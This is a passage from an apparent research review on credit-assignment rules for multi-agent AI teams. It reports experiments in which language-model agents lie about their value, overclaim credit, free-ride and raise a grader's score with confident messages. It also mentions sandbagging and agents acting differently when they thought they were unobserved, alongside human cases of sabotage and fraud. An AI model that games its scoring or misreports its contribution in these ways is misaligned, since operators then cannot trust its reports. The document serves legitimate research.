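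The grader gave generous scores to all the teams and single agents. On average, programs that failed received 0.61 and programs that passed received 0.73. For example, a function for counting repeated text received 0.8 even though it missed overlapping matches. With these average scores, a team that passed half the tests would have a gap of 0.17 even if it had learned nothing about the grader. A team that passed 60% would have a gap of 0.08. The difference in pass rates accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.22.

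Park also reports that the effect grew with training, but the difference between the gaps under the two rules hardly changed. From halfway through training to the end, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under separate grades. Park did not measure the gap on the unseen problems before training, so we can't tell how much of it the agents learned.

It is also unclear why counterfactual credit should help, because the credit still comes from the grader's score. An agent that raises that score with a confident message still earns more credit under this rule. If the baseline in Park's rule did not depend on the agent's own output, the rule would push the agents towards the same goal as the full score, with a different amount of noise.

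Park's training method may differ from this because, as the paper describes it, an agent's credit multiplies a number that measures how much better or worse the run scored than other runs on the same problem. If an agent's message lowers the grader's score in a run that scores below average, both numbers are negative, so their product is positive and training reinforces the message. The result may therefore depend on this multiplication as well as on the credit rule.

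The paper mentions no peer review, and Park acknowledges that the project tests only one pair of models on one kind of task. Park also reports that after 120 training steps, agents seemed to behave differently when they believed the chat was private, but the difference disappeared with more runs and 240 steps. The experiment is worth repeating with an untrained comparison and a stronger grader, but its ranking of the rules is too uncertain to guide an operator.

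### Agents that negotiate their own shares

An operator can let agents negotiate their scores instead of calculating them itself. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shapley-Coop* with language-model agents that each try to maximise their own reward. After a task, each agent estimates its contribution, proposes how to share the reward and gives its reasons. The others accept the proposal, reject it or make a counter-proposal.

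In the simplest game, one agent pays 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. If the agent at the door keeps the 10, nobody has a reason to pull the lever. An equal share of the net 9 gives each agent 4.5, so the agent at the door has to pay the other 5.5. Agents that could not negotiate consistently failed to cooperate, while agents using the full procedure cooperated and settled close to the equal share. When the procedure left out the final estimate of contributions, the first agent to reach an agreement often got too much.

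Hua and colleagues call the estimate a Shapley value, but their formula gives a leave-one-out score. The formula applies the Shapley weights to the same number for every group: the full team's result minus the result without the agent. The weights add up to 1, so they leave that number unchanged. The agents' scores therefore may not add up to the team's result, and the negotiation has to settle the difference.

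In a second game, four agents fight a monster together. An attack earns an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earns only 0.5, although the team needs all three. The full procedure led agents to share the protective work more evenly. The credit shares they negotiated came within 3 percentage points of those the researchers had calculated from damage, healing and protection. Agents had little room to misstate their contributions, since they could all consult the same record of the game.

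The agents had more freedom in the third test, a simulated software company that built a drawing program. Each agent had a job title and argued for its own importance. The programmer asked for up to 40% of the credit and said, "Without me, no app exists." The chief executive first asked for 20%, the product officer for 25% and the technology officer for 15%. These four requests added up to as much as 100%, which would leave nothing for the code reviewer and the counselor. After the others objected, the chief executive settled for 5% and the programmer for 35%. The reviewer and the counselor received 30% together.

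The researchers compared the results with a project-management measure that weights code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. In this task, most shares fell within the range the measure allowed. In another task, a body-mass calculator, the technology officer received 25%, although the measure allowed at most 11.7%. The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and also received 25%, below the measure's minimum of 30.9%. The technology officer may have argued better, or the agents may have assumed that someone with that title deserved a large share.

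An agent in Shapley-Coop could therefore overstate its contribution, and some agents asked for more than they got. But Hua and colleagues did not test misreporting, either by instructing agents to exaggerate or by measuring how far an agent's claims departed from its record. A high opening request doesn't show that an agent misrepresented what it had done, because it is also an ordinary bargaining move.

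### Agents that state their own value

Experimenters can measure exaggeration directly when they know each agent's true value. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had two copies of the same model divide 100 tokens. Each copy privately knew what the tokens were worth to it. After three rounds of discussion, each stated a value and received a share of the tokens in proportion to it. Proportional division is safe when the inputs are verified, but these stated values were not. If both true values are 20 and one agent states 220 while the other is truthful, the first agent's share rises from 50 tokens to about 92.

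The researchers varied a penalty for false statements, the difference between the two true values, and the prompt, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to explicitly allowing it. They counted a statement as a lie if it exceeded the true value by more than 10%. The penalty had the largest effect on how often six current models lied, more than twice the effect of the prompt. When the penalty was 250, so that lying could never benefit the agent, the five models that reason at length before answering almost stopped lying, while the sixth, Llama 3.3, hardly changed.

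Claude Opus 4.7 lied in 11.9% of cases, and only 6% of its lies overstated the value by more than 200, compared with 76% to 100% of lies for the other four reasoning models. The overall rates combine prompts that allowed manipulation with prompts that forbade it, so they do not measure how often an agent exaggerates when its instructions don't mention manipulation.

Another of their games tests free riding under equal division. Six agents each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a pool, which is multiplied and divided equally. With a multiplier of 1.8, each token that an agent contributes returns 0.3 tokens to that agent and 1.8 to the group as a whole. Grok 4 kept back none of its tokens when the prompt forbade manipulation and 96% of them when the prompt allowed it. Llama 3.3 kept back 42% even when manipulation was forbidden.

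Stressing the goal in the prompt made little difference in this game, while the penalty in the bargaining game, which changed what each agent received, made a large difference. Operators who only tell agents about a credit rule may therefore see less manipulation than operators who reward or train agents by it.

Zaman and colleagues also tested biased ratings. Five agents rated four candidates, and one agent had a private connection to one candidate. Before any discussion, that agent rated its connected candidate well above comparable ones. When the prompt allowed manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias reached 19.7 points on a 20-point scale. The bias depended most on how strong the candidates were. Because the agents rated outsiders rather than one another, the test doesn't show whether an agent would give a teammate a low rating to increase its own share of the credit.

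How much a model manipulated in one task also did little to predict how much it manipulated in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each of five tasks by how much they manipulated when the prompt allowed it. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero. An operator who finds that a model states its value honestly can't assume it will also rate others honestly.

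### Splitting and sabotage by AI agents

None of these experiments shows a language-model agent choosing on its own to split its identity or weaken the team that would exist without it. Most gave agents no opportunity to do so. The researchers fixed the number of agents in every test, so no agent could register twice. Ben-Gal and Tong's agents answered separately and did not see one another's work, so they could not damage it.

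Park's agents shared a chat, and under counterfactual credit an agent could have gained credit by making its teammates depend on it. Park tested something close to this by replacing one trained agent with its untrained version. In the three-agent teams, the grader's score changed by 0.03 or less, so no agent had become hard to replace. But training was short and the untrained version could already write code, so this is weak evidence about agents that train for longer.

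An agent that learned to reproduce a teammate's work would earn half the Shapley credit for it, just as two sellers of the same file in the data market each receive half the credit. Training on this signal would therefore reinforce the copying. Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley credit also removes the incentive to duplicate a teammate's work, because a duplicate adds almost nothing. That is true of an agent that always joins last, but the Shapley value also counts the orders in which the copying agent joins before the teammate. Yang and colleagues did not test whether agents learn to copy.

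## Evidence from people and firms paid by measured contribution

Unlike most of the AI agents in these experiments, people and firms can often enter twice or weaken a teammate. People and firms also usually know how their pay is calculated, and they keep what they gain. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments with students, Bitcoin mining, online advertising and electricity markets.

### Sabotage when pay depends on rank

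Many firms give promotions or bonuses to workers who do better than their colleagues, an arrangement economists call a tournament. A worker can win by working harder or by making rivals do worse. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, modelled this choice and concluded that narrowing pay gaps somewhat makes a firm more efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour.

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the theory with 336 students in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009; journal version 2011). The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of one employer and three workers. Each worker chose an effort level e from 0 to 100, at a cost of e²/70, and a sabotage level s from 0 to 50, at a cost of s²/20. A worker's output was their effort, plus a random number between −60 and 60, minus the other two workers' sabotage levels. The worker with the highest output won the larger prize.

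Because luck spans 120 units, one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 1/120 when the workers are evenly matched. One more unit of sabotage does the same, since it lowers each rival's output by one unit. If the gap between the prizes is Δ, a unit of either is worth Δ/120. A worker who adds units of each until the next one costs Δ/120 chooses effort of 7Δ/24 and sabotage of Δ/12. The table compares the predicted and measured rises over equal prizes across three versions of the experiment with 48 groups.

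| Prize gap | Effort, predicted | Effort, measured | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, measured | Output, predicted | Output, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 | 18 | 4.9 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 24 | 4.7 |

Effort and sabotage both rose clearly with the gap, but less than predicted. On average, each extra unit of gap added 0.11 units of effort and 0.04 units of sabotage. Each unit of sabotage hit two rivals, so sabotage cancelled about three quarters of the extra effort, and output hardly rose.

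In a larger group, sabotage could cancel all of the workers' effort. At a pay gap of 96, the theory predicts effort of 28 and sabotage of 8 per worker whatever the size of the group. Each worker's net output is then 28 − 2 × 8 = 12 in a group of three but 28 − 4 × 8 = −4 in a group of five, where the prize leaves the employer worse off than equal pay. This assumes that a worker can harm four rivals as easily as two, which is more plausible for damage to a shared tool than for rumours about one colleague.

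Harbring and Irlenbusch also found two ways to reduce sabotage. In the basic version, the instructions were neutral and called the two choices A and B. When the instructions described a workplace and used the word "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 and output rose from 15.4 to 20.8. When the employer and workers could exchange messages, sabotage fell to 4.4 and output rose to 34.7. Employers in those groups chose equal pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% in the basic version. The effect of messages on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when the group had no more rounds to play together.

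Some students sabotaged each other even under equal pay, where it cost them money and gained them nothing. Sabotage averaged 5.7 out of 50 in the basic version. Spite, boredom or confusion about the neutral instructions could each explain this. Explicitly calling it sabotage reduced the average to 2.3.

### Biased reports about colleagues

The students in that experiment destroyed output by choosing a number, whereas people in real offices more often misreport what their colleagues did. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm studied such misreporting with 160 students in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2010). In each session, eight students spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Everyone then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier did the same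 as an independent check.

Under piece rates, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the most productive student also won $25. A supervisor's assessment determined pay in both conditions. A third condition added peer review to the tournament, so pay and the prize depended on the average of the supervisor's assessment and those of the seven rivals.

| | Envelopes per student | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
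|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rates | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament with peer review | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

With peer review, students credited one another with about two (21%) fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did. They undercounted the most productive rivals the most. When a rival had produced four more envelopes than the student counting them, that student typically reported a lead of three. Students also underrated the quality of rivals' work, which is easier to excuse than miscounting.

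A student who cared only about the money would have reported zero for every rival. Of roughly 280 counts in this condition, only nine were zero and almost half were correct. So most of the students made little or no use of a manipulation that was free, obvious and profitable. An operator can't assume AI agents will show the same restraint, since Zaman and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they lie about their value.

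The expectation of biased reports reduced output more than the reports themselves did. Students in the tournament with peer review produced 2.5 fewer envelopes than those in the plain tournament, and also fewer than those on piece rates. Only 60% of the students in the peer-review tournament expected their rivals to report their output correctly, compared with 88% of all participants. Once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for this expectation, the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared. But they asked about it at the end of the session, so some students may have formed the expectation after marking down their own rivals.

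Even without biased reports, the prize was expensive. It added about 9.4 quality-adjusted envelopes per group of eight and cost $25 plus $9.40 in piece-rate pay, so it benefited an employer only if each envelope was worth at least $3.67.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, because people hide sabotage. Both papers cite a survey of Australian workplaces, which found that workers were less willing to help colleagues where promotion incentives were strong. They also cite a study of football, which found that teams put more effort into both attacking and foul play when the rewards for winning increased. Carpenter and colleagues report that the number of goals didn't change.

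### How far tournaments resemble contribution scores

A tournament rewards sabotage more readily than the Shapley value does, because in a tournament A gains from any damage to B. As the rewrite of the shared module showed, A gains under the Shapley value only if the damage reduces the number of tests B passes alone by more than it reduces the number the pair passes.

The difference shrinks when an operator divides a fixed payment in proportion to the scores. Suppose A destroys some of B's code, so that B alone and the pair each pass 4 fewer tests. A's Shapley value stays at 5, but B's falls from 7 to 3, so A's share of the payment rises from 42% to 62.5%. The student experiments are therefore most relevant to operators who pay out a fixed budget, rank agents, or keep only the best ones.

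The most direct fix is to stop basing pay on comparisons between team members. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* argues that a firm can benefit from promising team members identical pay even when their abilities differ, because nobody can then improve their own terms by sabotaging a teammate. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's basic version, equal pay reduced effort from 37.9 to 24.9 but output only from 16.0 to 13.6.

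### Mining pools and the timing of work

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose public record of transactions grows one block at a time. Computers called miners make random guesses until one guess passes a difficult test. The miner that finds this guess, called a full solution, can add the next block and receive new coins. A small miner might take months or years to find a full solution, so most miners join a pool, which shares the reward whenever any member finds one.

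The pool measures work by counting partial solutions, which are guesses that pass an easier version of the test. A member can't find partial solutions without doing the real work, and on average one in every D partial solutions is also a full one. If a full solution is worth B, the fair payment for a partial solution is B/D.

The obvious rule is to wait until somebody finds a full solution and then divide the reward B in proportion to the partial solutions each member has submitted since the previous full solution. *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (Rosenfeld, 2011) explains how members can exploit this rule. Suppose B is 1,000 and a round takes D = 1,000 partial solutions on average, so the fair payment for each is 1. If the round ends after 500 partial solutions, each earns 2. If it ends after 2,000, each earns 0.5. Members can't predict when a round will end, but they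 can see how long it has lasted, and once it passes 1,000 partial solutions, each is certain to earn less than 1. A member therefore does best to work in new rounds and leave for another pool when the round gets old, which miners call pool hopping.

A member gains most by leaving when the number of partial solutions reaches 43.5% of D. A member who follows this strategy perfectly, and otherwise mines alone, earns 1.28 times the fair amount, or 2.56 times with ten such pools to hop between. In the worst case, when hoppers join every new round in large numbers, members who stay earn only 56.5% of the fair amount. These are theoretical limits, and Rosenfeld expected smaller losses in practice. But miners did build software for pool hopping, and *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) describes one such tool, Bithopper, as successful.

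Rosenfeld proves that no rule of this type can avoid the problem. Suppose a pool divides a fixed reward B among the members who worked in the round, and every partial solution must have an expected payment of B/D when a member submits it. The first partial solution has a 1/D chance of being a full one, in which case it is the only one in the round and earns all of B. That alone makes its expected payment B/D, so it must earn nothing if the round continues. The second must then earn all of B if it ends the round and nothing otherwise, and the same applies to each later one. The whole reward therefore always goes to whoever finds the full solution, which is the same as mining alone.

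The repairs drop one of the theorem's assumptions. One pays for the last N partial solutions before each full one, even if members submitted some of them in earlier rounds. Another immediately pays the fair B/D for every partial solution and lets the operator keep the pool's earnings, which shifts all the members' risk to the operator. Rosenfeld calculates that with a reward of 50 bitcoins and a 5% fee, an operator needs reserves of about 3,454 bitcoins to keep the chance of eventual bankruptcy below one in a thousand. An operator who charges 1% and holds 500 bitcoins has an 82% chance of going bankrupt.

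### Delaying or withholding the full solution

A member can also manipulate when the pool gets paid. Schrijvers, Bonneau and colleagues show in *Incentive Compatibility of Bitcoin Mining Pool Reward Functions* that proportional division can reward a member for delaying the report of a full solution, even if no other pool exists. Suppose a member has half the pool's computing power, D is 20, and the member has been unlucky and found only 2 of the round's 10 partial solutions, counting the full one. Reporting it now earns 20% of the reward. If the member waits until somebody finds one more partial solution, the expected share rises to 22.7%, because the member has a 50% chance of finding it. Waiting keeps the whole pool working on a solved problem and delays the next round, which costs the member 2.5% of a reward, slightly less than the 2.7% gained.

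Schrijvers and colleagues propose a rule for rounds with fewer than D partial solutions that pays 1/D of the reward for each one and gives the remainder to the member who found the full solution. In longer rounds, the rule divides the reward in proportion to partial solutions. No member gains by delaying a report under this rule, and on average about 63% of the money still goes to partial solutions. In a simulation, a member with 0.1% of the pool's power was almost certain to earn a tenth of a reward within 200 rounds, compared with 150 under proportional division and about 7,000 when mining alone.

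Their model contains one pool that nobody can leave, but Rosenfeld's theorem applies to their rule, so members can still gain by hopping between pools. The first partial solution in a round earns on average about 1.85 times the fair amount, and one submitted just after the round passes D earns about 0.6 times. Under proportional division, the first one earns on average about 14 times the fair amount at Bitcoin's 2011 difficulty.

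| Rule | Hopping between pools | Delaying a full solution | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional division of each round | Gains up to 1.28 with one pool | Can gain | Members |
| Fixed payment per partial solution | No gain | No gain | Operator |
| Last N partial solutions | No gain | No gain if N is at least D | Members |
| Schrijvers and colleagues' rule | Some gain | No gain | Members |

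A member can go further and never report a full solution. The pool still pays for the member's partial solutions, which are almost all of what the member submits. Rosenfeld considered this pure sabotage. If the member has 10% of the pool's power, everyone in a pool that shares its actual earnings, including the saboteur, earns 10% less. If the operator instead pays a fixed amount per partial solution and charges a 3% fee, the operator loses 7% of the value of each partial solution.

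*The Tight Bound for Pure Price of Anarchy* (2021) credits Luu and colleagues with later showing that a single attacker can earn more by withholding than by honest mining. The network adjusts the difficulty to keep full solutions appearing at a steady rate, so when some miners destroy theirs, everyone else finds them more easily.

Suppose an attacker has 20% of the network's power, a pool has another 20%, and other miners have the remaining 60%. The attacker moves 2 of its 20 percentage points into the pool and withholds every full solution it finds there. After the difficulty adjusts, the attacker earns 20.2% of all rewards, 1.01 times what it would earn by mining honestly. The share of the pool's honest members falls from 20% to 18.6%. The other miners' share rises from 60% to 61.2%, a proportionally larger gain than the attacker's. If the attacker moves 5 points instead of 2, it gains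 nothing.

Pools can attack each other this way. According to *The Miner's Dilemma* (2014), when two pools each have a minority of the network's power, the only stable outcome is that both attack, and both then earn less than if neither had.

### A loss that nobody could explain

The best-known reported case is from 2014, when the Eligius pool lost income to a member that submitted partial solutions but no full ones. The loss was roughly 300 bitcoins according to a glossary from the mining company D-Central, which is a weak source for the figure. In December 2015, Hansen, who operated another pool, quoted an email from a developer who wrote that nobody had clearly established whether Eligius had been attacked. Miners at the time assumed that the member had faulty hardware.

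The reward was then 25 bitcoins per full solution, so 300 bitcoins is 12 full solutions. A member who should have found 12 would have about a 6 in a million chance of finding none through bad luck. The statistics can therefore show that something is wrong, but they cannot distinguish a broken machine from sabotage, because both lead to the same submissions. An operator of an AI team has the same difficulty telling whether an agent is sandbagging or failing.

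A member can defeat even the statistical test by splitting its work across many accounts. If the same member had registered as 12 accounts, each would have been expected to find one full solution, and an honest account with that expectation finds none 37% of the time. The extra accounts help only by hiding the evidence. They earn no more for the same partial solutions, so the false-name results about pay would not predict them.

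To prevent withholding, Rosenfeld proposes that the pool keep secret a number needed for the final check, so that a member could not tell a full solution from a partial one and would have to submit both. This would require changing Bitcoin itself. He also considers sending members problems with known solutions and flagging those who don't return the solutions, but he expects this to miss many attackers and accuse some honest members.

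An AI operator can copy the principle by keeping an agent from knowing which of its outputs decide the team's result. In other respects, mining pools are an easy case for measuring contribution, because each guess is as useful as any other, members' work doesn't interact, and the pool can check a solution with almost no computation. Even so, the simplest proportional rule failed in two ways.

### Claiming sales that would have happened anyway

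A shop that advertises online usually reaches the same customer through several channels, such as search results, social media and affiliates (websites that earn a commission for sending buyers). The simplest attribution rule, last-click credit, gives the whole commission to the channel whose link the customer clicked last before buying. A cookie (a small file in the customer's browser) or a record on the phone usually stores the click.

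This rule pays the affiliate with the last click, whether or not that click affected the sale. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a day, would sell as many without affiliates, and pays $5 per credited sale. An affiliate that plants a click record in the browsers of 20 buyers a day earns $100 a day, even though its leave-one-out score is zero.

Affiliates can take credit for sales they did not cause by cookie stuffing, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser load an affiliate link to the shop without the visitor seeing or clicking it. The equivalent in mobile advertising is click flooding, in which an advertising network reports huge numbers of false clicks from many phones. When one of the owners later installs the app, the network gets credit for the install because its click was the most recent.

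US federal prosecutors brought criminal cases over cookie stuffing in eBay's affiliate program. One case involved Kessler's Flying Circus, an affiliate that received more than $5 million in commissions from eBay in 2006 and 2007. One of its owners pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2013, admitting to gains of between $200,000 and $400,000, and was sentenced to 15 months in prison in 2014. The large gap between the total commissions and the admitted gains reflects how hard it is to separate commissions for planted cookies from commissions for real referrals afterward.

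*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018) compares last-click credit with the Shapley value in a game-theoretic model of one advertiser and several publishers that reach the same customers. In the model, last-click credit gives publishers too strong an incentive to show advertisements and often lowers the advertiser's profit. Shapley credit gives the advertiser a higher profit than last-click credit does, at the publishers' expense.

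His result is about honest but excessive advertising, so it doesn't show that the Shapley value stops false clicks. To compute the Shapley value, the advertiser needs to know how many customers would have bought without each channel, and often estimates this from the same click records. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop and 100 buy. An affiliate plants click records on 200 visitors who have reached the checkout page, and 80 of them buy. Of the other 800 visitors, 20 buy. In the records, the purchase rate is 40% with the affiliate and 2.5% without it, so an estimate based on them credits the affiliate with about 75 sales, although it caused none.

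The advertiser can test whether the affiliate causes sales by switching it off for a randomly chosen half of the visitors. If the affiliate has no effect, about the same share of people will buy in both halves. If it does work, the advertiser loses some sales during the test. The test also measures only a channel's leave-one-out score, and testing combinations of channels takes many more groups.

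Operators of AI teams can run this test more easily than shops, because they can repeat a job without one of the agents, while a shop can't repeat the same sale. But methods that assign credit from the record of a single run have the same limitation as a shop's click records. An agent that restates a teammate's correct answer just before the final output could appear to be its source, much as an affiliate that plants a cookie at the checkout appears to have brought in the customer. The experiments with AI agents didn't test this.

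### Raising the baseline before cutting back

Electricity grid operators sometimes pay large customers to use less power when demand is high. An operator can measure what a customer used but not what it would have used without the payment, so it estimates a baseline from the customer's use on earlier days and pays for any reduction below it. This is a leave-one-out score in which the customer's own past behaviour sets the counterfactual.

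Suppose a paper mill needs 100 megawatts, generates 80 in its own plant and buys 20. During a five-day baseline period, it switches off its plant for eight hours a day and buys all 100. The extra 3,200 megawatt-hours cost, say, $40 each more than generating them itself, or $128,000. Then it switches the plant back on and buys 20 again, as it did before the baseline period. The grid operator counts this as a reduction of 80 megawatts from the baseline. It pays the mill $60 per megawatt-hour for eight hours a day, or $38,400 a day, so the mill recovers its costs on the fourth day. After 20 days, the mill has received $768,000.

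The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the country's wholesale power markets, concluded that two paper mills in Maine had used this kind of scheme in a New England program. According to FERC, each mill cut its normal on-site generation while the program measured its baseline, then resumed it and collected payments for a reduction that had not happened. In a settlement FERC approved in March 2013, Rumford Paper Company agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty and return about $2.8 million. In August 2013, FERC ordered Lincoln Paper and Tissue, which disputed the finding, to pay a $5 million penalty and return about $379,000.

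The baseline calculation left out days on which the grid operator had accepted a customer's offer to reduce its use, so that a real reduction wouldn't lower the baseline. A mill whose offer was accepted almost every day therefore kept its inflated baseline for months. An operator can shorten the benefit by requiring a new baseline measurement at intervals. It can make inflation harder by measuring the customer's own generation as well as its purchases, or by drawing the baseline from a long period before the customer joined. Each change reduces the opportunity for manipulation but also excludes some honest customers whose needs have changed.

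These cases show that the advice to measure a baseline before an agent acts does not always work. An early measurement does not help if A knows when it happens and can weaken B first. It also does not help if the operator scores A on its improvement over its own earlier results, because A can do badly during the measurement. An operator of AI agents can hide the measurement or run it on a clean copy, but a grid operator cannot do either with a paper mill.

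### The three manipulations in these cases

In all of these cases, the payer couldn't observe what would have happened without the person or firm it was paying, so it paid for something it could observe, such as envelope counts, partial solutions, clicks or meter readings. The manipulators changed the inputs to the formula rather than the formula itself.

| Case | What sets the pay | Manipulation | Closest of the three | Size |
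|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student tournaments | Rank by output | Destroying rivals' output | Weakening others | Cancelled about three quarters of the extra effort |
| Envelopes with peer review | Colleagues' reports | Undercounting and marking down | Weakening others, on paper | 21% of rivals' output |
| Pool hopping | Partial solutions in a round | Working only in new rounds | Moving effort to better-paid work | Up to 1.28 with one pool, 2.56 with ten (theory) |
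| Withholding full solutions | Partial solutions | Keeping back the result that the pool needs | Neglecting unscored work | Possibly 300 bitcoins at Eligius |
| Cookie stuffing | Last click | Planting false clicks | Making the team without the agent look weaker | $200,000 to $400,000 admitted |
| Inflated baselines | Use below the baseline | Buying more power while the baseline is set | Making the team without the agent look weaker | $2.8 million and $379,000 returned |

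Withholding is a pure case of the multitask problem, because the pool scores partial solutions but earns money only from full ones. The affiliates and paper mills misrepresented what sales or power use would have been without them, without harming any teammate. This has the same effect on a leave-one-out score as real damage.

None of the cases shows a participant raising their pay by splitting into false names. Most of the payers pay per unit or in proportion to units, so splitting gains nothing. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how people behave when paid by the Shapley value or by equal division.

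The enforcement cases include only manipulation that investigators caught. They show that some firms will manipulate a measured contribution for a few hundred thousand dollars, even at the risk of prosecution, but not how many do. The student experiments measured how often people manipulate, but for stakes of about $25 or less and among people who would probably meet again on campus. Unlike the firms and students, AI agents don't face prison or embarrassment, and an operator can log everything they do. Training that rewards a higher score can also reinforce a manipulation that no agent planned, whereas the firms had to work out their schemes and decide to take the risk.
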